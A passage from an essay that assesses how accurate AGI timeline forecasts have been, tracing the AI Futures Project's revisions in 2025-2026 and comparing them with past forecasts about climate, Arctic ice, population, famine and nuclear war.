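Elon Musk's record is much worse. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026), a machine-compiled list, includes six of his predictions. He promised that a car would drive itself across America in 2017 and that Tesla would have a million robotaxis in 2020. In 2020 he also predicted that AI would become vastly smarter than people within five years, and he later said he expected AI to be smarter than any human in 2025. Sam Altman was more careful, writing in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. The computer scientist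 Cal Newport treated this as a failed prediction in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* and resolved to write about what existing AI does instead of reacting to predictions.

Of the 44 statements on Keenable's list, 42 were too optimistic. But the list contains only missed deadlines, so it will never include someone who in 2024 expected AI to solve a Millennium problem by 2054, even though that person has made a far larger error than Amodei.

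A similar problem affects *2025 in AI predictions*, a LessWrong review which found that predictions about 2025 had mostly overestimated AI. Its author warned that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect something impressive. The surveys avoid this problem because all participants, including those who would never have volunteered a prediction, answer the same questions. This probably explains much of why the surveys mostly found underestimates while the collections of famous quotations mostly found overestimates.

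Even Todd, who is more sympathetic to company leaders than most, found that their forecasts were too early. Their errors fit the charge of motivated reasoning better than anything from safety researchers does. But leaders mostly predict their own companies' projects, and people in every trade underestimate how long their own projects will take, which could also explain the errors. Ordinary company staff are harder to judge because nobody has published a scored set of their forecasts. Of Anthropic's respondents, 91% expect a Nobel-level discovery, but it isn't due until 2030.

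### High scores and an ordinary economy

Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. In 2025, Todd wrote that most of the economy would probably carry on much as normal for a while. AI is still far from replacing the people whose work it assists, but its use at work has grown somewhat faster than the panel expected. At the end of 2025 it assisted with 5.7% of work tasks, while most panellists had forecast 4%.

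Most definitions of AGI are about doing people's jobs, whereas most of the scored questions are about passing tests. RE-Bench, for example, is meant to measure AI research, but Epoch AI notes that the benchmark's tasks are unusually tidy and give quick feedback, unlike real research on millions of lines of code. An AI can therefore beat the human baseline without being able to replace a researcher. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models have become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted. The best evidence against this view is revenue, which grew faster than either side expected.

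Two forecasters can agree about every test score and still disagree about AGI by decades. Lifland and Ege Erdil differ mainly over how much the scores show about progress towards AGI. If AI scores 94% on FrontierMath, Lifland can count that as progress towards AGI, while Erdil can accept the score and keep a date in the 2040s or later. Accurate predictions of test scores therefore don't show which of them is leaning towards the answer he prefers.

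The 2022 tournament did include a question about AGI itself, which was whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. If he does, the specialists will look more accurate, having given that outcome nine times the probability, but if he doesn't, the two groups will look almost equally accurate, because superforecasters gave that outcome 99% and specialists 91%.

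## When short-timeline forecasters moved their dates later

We would expect someone attached to the idea that AGI is near to accept signs of fast progress readily and look for flaws in signs of slow progress. The second half of 2025 was a good test, because AI disappointed many of the people who had expected the most from it. Several of them moved their dates for AGI later.

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* is the fullest record of such changes. Its table lists the median dates that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland gave for AGI, with some forecasts dating back to 2018. The project defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some early forecasts were for other milestones, which the table names.

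| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| 2020 | about 2050 early in the year, 2030 in November ("point of no return") | 2041 (weakly general AI) |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 (transformative AI) |
| 2022 | 2029 early in the year, 2027 in December | 2050 in July |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
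| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's first two dates are rough conversions from the probability he gave for human-level AI by 2040. The last row is based on the project's statement that its AGI medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

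Most of Kokotajlo's shift towards earlier dates happened before he joined OpenAI in 2022, so his shares there can't explain it. His median fell from 2029 to 2027 in the year he joined, but ChatGPT also came out that year.

In his notes on how his views changed, Lifland says he discounted short timelines in 2021 because he thought people in AI and AI safety were biased towards them or selected for them. Critics now make the same charge against him. A year later he said he had "badly underestimated" progress on two of the tests in the 2022 forecasting tournament. In mid-2024 he moved his median three years earlier, and he thinks this was at least partly because he had been spending time with people who had shorter timelines. They may have persuaded him with good arguments, but he no longer remembers exactly why he changed his mind.

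### Why the scenario was called *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described AI taking over AI research during 2027, although the team's median forecasts were all later. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when they started writing, Lifland told AXRP, but it had moved to 2028 by publication. Scott Alexander explained at the launch, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, that the team had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely single year, and "because it would be annoying to change". He suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that events would probably go more slowly.

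The most likely year can be earlier than the median, as it was in Shane Legg's 2011 forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and less in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total first passes 50%.

Many readers took the title of the AI 2027 scenario as a firm prediction. *my ai predictions for 2027*, a LessWrong post, imagines its writer gloating at Christmas 2027 about having been right that the scenario was far too fast. Someone replying on behalf of the scenario's authors said that they all also expected things to take longer than 2027, and asked for the critic's own median forecast.

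AI 2027 added a note on 22 November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been its authors' most likely year for AGI. Their medians had moved later by then, but Alexander's launch post shows that the note wasn't an after-the-fact excuse. Still, a title with an earlier date than any author's median was bound to make AGI seem closer than the authors thought it was.

### The retreat of 2025

The project moved its dates later, as did many other people. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for Benjamin Todd's charity 80,000 Hours, describes the swing in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026). By the start of 2025, OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had made short timelines popular. Sam Altman said OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and Demis Hassabis thought AGI was probably three to five years away.

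Companies had trained the new models on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and hoped the skill would carry over to messier work. It mostly didn't, and the models still couldn't reliably book a flight. Analysts also concluded that more than two-thirds of the improvement came from giving models longer to think. Companies could increase thinking time from nothing to a minute, but the world didn't have enough chips to go from one minute to 100.

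Over the year, the Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033. A senior employee of an AI company told Wiblin that he had lengthened his timeline because of the poor results outside mathematics and programming. If he owned shares, this change went against his financial interest.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also reconsidered his dates. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote in August that there had been reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have led to AI completing eight-hour programming tasks half the time by then. Instead, there had been no large jump, and AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 210 days historically. Kokotajlo broadly agreed after discussing it with Greenblatt, and moved his median to the end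 of 2029.

Kokotajlo and Greenblatt compared progress with the faster progress they had thought possible. Someone determined to keep an early date could instead have pointed out that progress was about 50% faster than its historical rate.

In December 2025 the project published a new model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier one, mainly because the project now assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. The earlier model had also left out that improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Wiblin reports that correcting this added one to two years.

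The forecasters' own dates moved less than the model's. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. Lifland had set his own dates later than the earlier model's output because he thought the model might be missing something.

### The return in 2026

Wiblin recorded his explanation of why forecasters had moved their dates later on 29 January 2026. By July, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) was calling that explanation perhaps "the worst-timed thing I've ever published". Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had convinced tens of thousands of programmers that they could leave AI to finish substantial projects alone. Wiblin also now thought that giving models longer to think had mattered less than people believed in 2025, which weakened one of the main reasons for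 the later dates.

The project's dates for the Automated Coder, an easier milestone than AGI, moved earlier twice.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April the AI Futures Project gave several reasons for changing its forecasts. METR had revised its measurements, and new models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had continued the fast trend of the previous two years. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

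Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the task length an Automated Coder would need to handle with an 80% success rate, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the time horizon doubles every four months, this change brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of his total shift. An impression of a new model leaves much more room for bias than a measured doubling time.

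In August the project tried to limit such bias. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two ways of forecasting the Automated Coder, based on coding uplift and on companies' revenue, to the existing one based on time horizons. All three gave Kokotajlo similar dates. The authors chose their numbers before seeing the results, as far as they could, to avoid subconsciously confirming their existing views.

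This is a weaker safeguard than the one in the mock lawsuits, where some participants read the file before they knew their side. Kokotajlo knew his previous forecast and could see that a shorter doubling time would give an earlier date. But one of his choices went against the suspected bias. Anthropic's staff surveys implied that the gain from AI was doubling about every 3.5 months, but he used five months, partly because he respected Lifland's and Greenblatt's judgement. In the simple model, this choice moved his date from about November 2027 to May 2028.

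The August dates may also partly reflect a change in the question. The authors decided to assume in all their forecasts that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. Some had already been assuming this, but for the others the change could only make their dates earlier.

The largest revision came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. All the authors now thought that, if nobody deliberately slowed development, 2027 would probably bring a "Superhuman AI Researcher", the point at which a company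 would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They gave AGI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

Lifland's shift was especially large. In August he had expected the Automated Coder in January 2030. An AI that can replace a company's researchers should also be able to replace its programmers, so his dates had moved at least two years earlier in three months.

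Others thought this was too much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thought many people were reacting to evidence they should have used months earlier. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that METR's report was about the automation of AI research and gave no evidence about whether such automation would quickly lead to AI that surpasses experts at everything else. People with long timelines usually doubt that it would.

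But some people with much later dates also think a very early date is plausible. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he gives about a 20% chance that AI speeding up its own development will make it more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%. Erdil co-founded a company that would profit from automation, so if financial interest explained their disagreement, his date should be the earlier one.

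### How the press reported the changes

Kokotajlo got little credit for moving his timeline later. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The Guardian used almost the same headline, and the Daily Mirror promised to reveal "exactly how long is left until terrifying end of humanity".

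The AI Futures Project complained that several of these stories compared the old most likely year with a new median or with the new model's output, which made the delay look longer than it was. Some also attributed the date on the project's website to Kokotajlo, though it came from Lifland's numbers. The project accepted that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently.

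On 12 October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026), published on a small AI news site, still reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2034. His January median was actually December 2030, and he had moved his dates earlier twice since then. Five weeks later, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) said in Defense One that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

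This coverage gave forecasters a reason not to announce later dates, and the project announced them anyway. But the project also stood to gain from announcing them, because forecasters build a reputation for honesty by changing their minds in public. It subtitled its April update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"

### What the revisions say about bias

Kokotajlo and Lifland did not protect their forecasts from all contrary evidence. During 2025, Kokotajlo's median moved about three and a half years later. A year passing without AGI would explain about one year of that shift, if he had thought AGI equally likely to arrive in any year. The rest came from treating the year's news as evidence against his earlier forecast.

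A subtler bias would make people slower to move their dates later than to move them earlier. Kokotajlo fits this pattern, because he took a year to move his date three and a half years later, then about three months to move it a year and a half earlier. Lifland fits it less well. He moved his date four years later in the seven months to November 2025, slightly faster than he moved it back the following spring. Both then moved their dates sharply earlier in November 2026. These speeds also depend on the strength of the news, and there is no agreed measure of how far each piece of news should have moved their dates.

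Both men also kept their dates close enough for their work to matter. Since the end of 2022, Kokotajlo's median has never been more than about five years away, and Lifland's was about nine years away at its furthest. A bias strong enough to rule out 2050 could still have left them free to move their dates between 2027 and 2035.

Their records aren't independent, either. Kokotajlo moved to 2028 in February 2025 mainly because an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic convinced him, and later that year he followed Greenblatt's reasoning. The forecasters also chose to make their dates public, and other people who lose confidence in short timelines may never publish a revision.

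Forecasters who moved their dates later along with everyone else did not necessarily show good judgement, because many of them may have made the same mistake. Wiblin notes that on Epoch AI's combined index of test scores, AI improved two to three times as fast after September 2024 as before, including during the months when forecasters were moving their dates later.

The November forecast will be a better test because it is due so soon. If 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher or a deliberate slowdown, the forecasters should move their dates later as readily as they moved them earlier after METR's report. If they were biased, they would be more likely to decide that a Superhuman AI Researcher was only a few months away.

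## Forecasting records of climate, population and nuclear campaigners

People who campaign against a danger often forecast when it will arrive, and some of their forecasts are now old enough to check. Warnings about climate change, overpopulation and nuclear war are precedents for short AI timelines, and critics accused some of the people who gave these warnings of exaggerating for money or attention. Scientists who modelled global temperature or population mostly did well, while people who gave an early date for a collapse did badly.

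### Fifty years of temperature projections

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) tested 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2001. The researchers searched for early papers that gave both future temperatures and carbon dioxide levels, then added the main projections from three reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that summarises climate research. They therefore didn't choose the projections for their accuracy.

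In ten of the 17 projections, the difference from the warming that followed was small enough to be due to chance. Of the rest, four projected too much warming and three too little.

A temperature projection can fail because the physics is wrong or because people emit more or less than the modeller assumed. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues compared warming with "forcing", the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other human influences trap, in watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.7 watts, which gives:

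warming per doubling of carbon dioxide = 3.7 × warming / increase in forcing

A model that projected 0.9°C of warming from 1.8 watts per square metre of forcing would be 50% too warm if the world then warmed by 0.6°C from 1.2 watts. But both pairs of figures give 1.85°C per doubling of CO2, so the model would have the right relationship between forcing and warming. Judged by that relationship, 14 of the 17 projections matched observations.

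The correction for forcing matters most for James Hansen, the NASA scientist who warned the US Senate about global warming in 1988 and later became a campaigner. The scenario his team called the most plausible projected 54% more warming than occurred. Much of the error came from overestimating methane and halocarbons, a family of industrial gases. Forcing grew 27% faster in the scenario than in reality. Adjusting for that difference (1.54 / 1.27) reduces the excess to about 21%, which is within measurement uncertainty.

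This record is slightly less impressive than it looks. Five of the 17 projections came from two of Hansen's papers, so they aren't independent. Several models from the 1970s were right partly by luck, because two errors cancelled. They ignored the time oceans take to warm, and they left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide. Gavin Schmidt, one of the four scientists who scored the projections, works at the NASA institute where Hansen's team built its model. But the four scientists published their code, and the earliest modellers projected warming when scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades.

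### Erring on the side of least drama

Sceptics have long said that climate scientists exaggerate to win funding and media attention. Jessica Taylor made nearly the same charge about AI. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that climate scientists instead err "on the side of least drama". They think scientists demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one, because their profession values restraint and critics punish overprediction more than underprediction.

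Their best example is sea level. In 2001 the IPCC projected a rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but the sea rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. In 2007 the IPCC projected a total rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. It left out any future acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica because its scientists didn't trust their models of it. Individual scientists who estimated that acceleration soon afterwards got totals as high as two metres.

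Brysse and colleagues also describe what happened to scientists who did sound an alarm. In February 1992, NASA researchers found high levels of an ozone-destroying chemical over the Arctic and warned that an ozone hole might open that spring. The rest of the winter was unusually warm, so the clouds needed for the reactions didn't form and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf for ideological reasons. A NASA spokesman said the agency wouldn't issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". The chemistry behind the warning was right, and a hole comparable to some of Antarctica's opened over the Arctic in 2011.

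Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested in an interview that scientists' best guesses about climate change were often more pessimistic than what the IPCC published. If so, this was strategic reporting that understated the danger rather than exaggerating it. This is one scientist's impression, although an ozone chemist who contributed to two IPCC reports also thought the reports had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities.

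The evidence for a general bias is weaker than the evidence on sea level. The IPCC's first report overestimated warming, and several of the reviews that Brysse and colleagues cite use much the same data. Brysse and colleagues also cite the Arctic's summer sea ice, which shrank far faster than models had projected and set record lows in 2007 and 2012. But Thoman (2026), in *Arctic 2026 Sea Ice Minimum*, finds no significant trend since 2007, although the typical minimum is 34% below its level in the early 1980s. It is therefore less clear now than it was in 2012 that the models projected much too slow a decline.

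Climate scientists need grants too, which gave them a motive to exaggerate, but their published projections don't show exaggeration. Their reluctance to alarm people resembles that of the academics who avoided naming early dates for AGI. A company leader who promises AGI to investors has less reason for such reluctance, because investors are unlikely to object to an exciting date.

### The ice-free Arctic summer

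In 2012 Peter Wadhams, an ocean physicist at Cambridge, told the Guardian that the Arctic would lose its summer ice in 2015 or 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *Arguing over when the Arctic Ocean will be ice free*. Scientists usually call the Arctic ice-free when less than 1 million square kilometres of ice remain. Wadhams was also a campaigner, calling for drastic cuts in carbon emissions, according to Atlas Obscura's *Climate Scientist Claims the Arctic Could Be Ice-Free This Summer*.

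| When Wadhams said it | When the ice would go |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 2015 or 2016 |
| 2014 | By 2020 |
| June 2015 | September 2015 |
| June 2016 | 2016 or 2017 |
| August 2016 | 2017 or 2018 |

The 2015 forecast is the easiest to score because he submitted a figure to a project that collects sea-ice forecasts. Climate Lab Book (2016) reports that he predicted 0.98 million square kilometres and that 4.6 million remained. The Independent carried his June 2016 forecast. Science Feedback, which asks scientists to review news stories, examined the one from August, and its reviewers thought an ice-free summer was 30 to 40 years away. In September 2026 the ice shrank to 4.60 million square kilometres, according to NSIDC's *Arctic sea ice minimum ties for tenth lowest* (2026).

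Wadhams was right that the ice was shrinking and why, but he wrongly expected a recent steep decline to continue until none was left. He published a book on the subject in 2016, which gave him a reason to want attention that year, but he had already been giving similar dates for years. There is no evidence that he would have chosen later dates without the book or his campaigning.

Other climate scientists disagreed with him. None of the 40 groups that submitted forecasts for 2016 expected even a record low, and the Climate Lab Book post warned that exaggeration could damage scientists' credibility. Campaigners weren't the only source of early dates. The Guardian reported that a sophisticated US Navy model showed the ice disappearing by 2016, but *Could Arctic summers be sea ice-free in three years' time* (Pidcock, 2013) explains that the date came from an older, simpler model.

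The project that scored Wadhams also shows that forecasters can be scored often without becoming much more accurate. In *400 predictions*, Hamilton and Stroeve (2016) analysed 484 forecasts of September ice made between 2008 and 2015, each only one to three months ahead. The median July forecast typically missed by 432,000 square kilometres, compared with 555,000 for repeating the previous year's figure and about 500,000 for extending the long-term trend. Forecasters got a score every autumn, but their accuracy didn't improve substantially over the eight years.

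They also gave too much weight to the latest result. After the record low of 2012, when 3.6 million square kilometres of ice remained, the median forecast for 2013 was 4 million, and the outcome was 5.35 million. Over the whole period, the median forecasts closely followed the previous year's ice and had almost no relation to how the ice actually changed from year to year. AI forecasters who moved to later dates in 2025 and to earlier ones in 2026 may have been doing the same thing, though AI progress carries over from year to year much more than the weather does.

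### Population and famine

The most famous failed warning came from Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist. In his 1968 book *The Population Bomb*, he wrote that the world was adding people faster than it could feed them, and that hundreds of millions would starve to death in the following decade. Demsas (2026), in a hostile column titled *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, credits him for being so specific.

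Famines in the 1970s probably killed a few million people. The worst were in Cambodia, where the Khmer Rouge government caused most of the starvation, and in Bangladesh. Ehrlich's forecast was therefore too high by a factor of at least 50. He also expected the world's death rate to rise, but it fell.

Ehrlich was right that the population would grow quickly, but wrong that this would lead to mass starvation. Farmers were already planting new varieties of wheat and rice that produced far more food per hectare, and India's wheat harvest grew by more than half between 1965 and 1970.

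Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, made the opposite mistake. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, describes how von Foerster and his co-authors assumed that technology would keep people fed, and calculated that the population would become infinite on that date. They had fitted a formula to estimates of past population:

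population in billions = 179 / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| November 2026 | Infinite | 8.3 |

For 30 years the real population was slightly above the formula's prediction, so the formula would have scored well in 1990. It later failed because people in most countries began to have fewer children. Forecasts in which AI speeds up AI research contain a similar feedback, with each advance bringing the next one sooner. A good fit so far is some evidence for such a forecast, but it can't show when the feedback will weaken.

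The United Nations' population projections have been far more accurate than Ehrlich's famine predictions. Its demographers estimate births, deaths and migration for each age group and country, then add them up. In 1958 their main projection for 2000 was about 6.3 billion, roughly 2% too high. A projection from the late 1960s, around the time of Ehrlich's book, was about 5% too high. Population is easier to predict than famine, because most of the people who will be alive in 20 years have already been born. Errors for individual countries are also larger and partly cancel in the total. But the method has a mechanism that demographers can check against each new census.

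### The bet on five metals

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would keep resources plentiful, challenged pessimists to bet on the price of any raw material. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bought $200 worth of each on paper. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in 1990 after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less.

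The world gained more than 800 million people over the decade, but all five metals became cheaper in real terms. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07 because the basket had lost about 58% of its value.

Simon was partly lucky, because metal prices were unusually high in 1980. Economists later tested the same bet over every ten-year period since 1900 and found that Ehrlich's side would have won about 60% of the time. The bet is weak evidence about whether population growth makes resources scarce, and no evidence about famine, which it didn't cover. In the 1990s Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon another bet, on 15 environmental trends, including rising temperatures. Simon declined because he wanted to bet on measures of human welfare, and each side preferred measures on which it expected to win.

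Losing the bet did little harm to Ehrlich's reputation among scientists. In 1990, the year he paid up, he received a MacArthur fellowship and shared the Crafoord Prize, one of the highest awards in ecology. In November 2026 the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences published a tribute that called him a "visionary" and, Demsas complains, put quotation marks around his "failed predictions". Much of his standing came from his research on butterflies and ecology, so he could keep it despite being wrong about famine.

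### Forecasts of nuclear war

In December 1960, C. P. Snow, a British novelist and former physicist, told a meeting of American scientists that if the arms race continued, some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years. He called this a certainty and used it to argue for arms control, which he admitted was also risky.

The arms race did continue, and by the end of 1970 no nuclear bomb had exploded outside a test. The closest calls with an accidental nuclear explosion were two crashes of American bombers, in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968. The ordinary explosives in some of the bombs detonated and scattered plutonium without causing a nuclear explosion. Snow had good reason to expect accidents, but not to be certain that a bomb would go off.

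Politicians also expected the bomb to spread much faster than it did. During the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy said there were signs that 10, 15 or 20 countries would be able to make nuclear weapons by the end of 1964. Five countries had tested one by then. As president in 1963, he feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. The actual number was six, or seven counting Israel's undeclared weapons, and today it is nine. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, so a high number helped his case.

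In 2004 Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, wrote that a nuclear terrorist attack on America within a decade was more likely than not. The following year Senator Richard Lugar published a survey of security experts, who on average gave a 29% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. Neither attack happened, but only Snow's forecast was clearly refuted. Events given a 29% chance should fail to happen 71% of the time.

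Experts have since given lower estimates, though possibly only because they were asked narrower questions. In a 2024 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. Spread evenly over the period, those figures are about 0.25% and 0.05% a year.

The decades without nuclear war since 1945 can rule out high estimates of the yearly chance of war but can barely distinguish between low ones. If that chance is the same every year, the chance of 80 years without nuclear war is (1 − yearly chance)^80.

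| Yearly chance of war | Chance of 80 quiet years |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 96% |
| 0.25% | 82% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 3.4% (the rate implied by 29% in ten years) | 6% |
| 10% | 0.02% |

Someone who initially thought 0.25% and 1% equally likely should now put about 65% on the lower figure. Reaching 95% would take roughly 400 years without nuclear war. Experts therefore rely heavily on near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis, and have to judge for themselves how close those came to war.

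Short AI timelines are much easier to test. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within three years, and repeats the forecast every three years until it arrives. If the forecaster is well calibrated, there is a one in eight chance that AGI still won't have arrived after nine years.

### When a warning prevents the disaster

A forecast of disaster can turn out wrong because people heeded it and prevented the disaster. Campaigners can claim this about almost any disaster that didn't happen, so the claim needs checking. It is plausible only if people acted on the danger in time and in a way that could have prevented it.

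Ehrlich fails this test. India adopted the kind of policy he wanted and sterilised more than 8 million people in 1976 and 1977, some of them under pressure. But preventing births in 1976 could do very little to prevent famine in the 1970s, and food production had already risen.

Kennedy's claim for 1975 is easier to excuse. Fear of a world with 20 nuclear powers helped bring about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which countries began signing in 1968, and some that had considered building a bomb, such as Sweden, gave up the idea. But the bomb was also expensive, and many countries could rely on American protection instead. His forecast for 1964 doesn't have this excuse, because the treaty came four years later.

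Hansen's projection shows how to settle the question properly. There was less warming than his team projected, partly because governments agreed in 1987 to phase out some halocarbons to protect the ozone layer. Hausfather and colleagues could test this explanation by using actual greenhouse gas levels in the comparison and checking whether the rest of the projection was accurate.

AI forecasters could similarly publish the growth in computing power and research spending that their predicted dates for AGI assume. Others could then check whether a slowdown had happened. If computing power grew as expected and AGI still hadn't arrived by the predicted date, the forecaster couldn't claim that campaigning had delayed it by causing a pause. This would work less well than it does for temperature because there is no agreed formula for turning computing power into a date for AGI.

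### Why nobody remembers the end of the world

Nobody would be left to record a correct warning of human extinction, so even a perfect forecaster could never build up a record of successes. People who dismiss such warnings often point out that every one so far has been wrong, but this would be true however dangerous the world had been.

Philosophers disagree about how much people can learn about a risk from having survived it. Imagine 100 planets, half with a 1% yearly chance of a war that kills everyone and half with a 0.1% chance. After 80 years, about 22 of the dangerous planets and 46 of the safer ones still have people. Someone who could be on any of these surviving planets should think it about 67% likely that theirs is one of the safer ones. But some philosophers argue that because people can only find themselves on a planet that survived, survival gives them no evidence about which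 kind it is.

Survivorship bias applies only to disasters that leave no witnesses. A famine that killed 300 million people, or a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, would have left billions of survivors, so the absence of such events is evidence against the forecasts that predicted them. The same is true of most AI timelines, because people would almost certainly have noticed if AGI had arrived in 2020. Our survival so far can't refute the claim that AGI will kill everyone, but a forecast that AGI will arrive by a given date is wrong if the date passes without it.

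### Which precedents AI timelines resemble

Four features help explain which warnings proved accurate: a measurable trend, a model that has passed tests, frequent scoring, and a forecaster whose reputation depends on being right. The table shows roughly how the cases compare.

| Forecast | Measured trend | Tested model | Frequent scoring | Standing depends on accuracy | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
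| World temperature | Yes | Yes | Possible every year, seldom done | Partly | Good |
| World population (UN) | Yes | Yes | At each new census | Yes | Good |
| First ice-free Arctic summer (Wadhams) | Yes | No | Each time a date passed | Partly | Bad |
| Mass famine (Ehrlich) | For population, not for famine | No | No | No | Very bad |
| Nuclear war | No | No | No | Little | Bad for confident forecasts, unknown for cautious ones |
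| Date of AGI | For test scores, revenue and computing power, not for AGI | No | For forecasts of a year or two | For some forecasters | Too early to say |

A tested model seems to matter most for accurate forecasts. Wadhams had a well-measured trend and faced repeated public tests, but still got the date badly wrong. Frequent scoring didn't help the sea-ice forecasters much either, though it made their failures easy to see. This pattern is only suggestive because there are so few cases and the judgements are rough.

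AI forecasters have better measurements to work from than people who warned of nuclear war did. Some, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, have also staked much of their reputation on their dates, whereas a company leader who sells a successful product can probably survive a bad forecast, as Ehrlich did. But AI forecasters have no tested account of how far today's trends have to go before they produce AGI. Their position is most like that of Wadhams, who had to guess how a measured decline would reach a threshold no one had seen it cross. It is also like that of Ehrlich, who was right about the trend but wrong about what it would cause.

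The comparison with AI forecasters has limits. Ehrlich's critics could point to rising harvests within a few years of his book, and Arctic sea ice stopped shrinking soon after Wadhams gave his first dates. Since 2021, however, AI has progressed faster than most scored forecasts predicted. That makes it less likely that AI forecasters have simply extended a brief burst of progress, but it doesn't show whether high benchmark scores will lead to AGI.

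### Famous failures and the missing base rate

These examples don't show how often campaigners' forecasts fail. People remember Ehrlich and Wadhams because they were so wrong, and a writer looking for examples finds them first. Suppose 200 campaigners gave dates for various dangers and half of them were right. If later writers remember 40 of the failures and only 10 of the successes, campaigners will seem to have been right 20% of the time instead of 50%. The bias could also run the other way, since people celebrate some campaigners who correctly predicted disasters.

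Only complete collections avoid this problem. Hausfather and colleagues set rules for which papers to include, and the sea-ice project kept every submitted forecast. But both collections consist mostly of forecasts by scientists doing technical work, so they are little help in judging how often campaigners are right. Measuring that would require gathering every dated warning from a movement, including those no newspaper reported, before knowing which ones came true. The AI surveys that have run since 2021 come closer to such a collection than any record the population or nuclear campaigners left.
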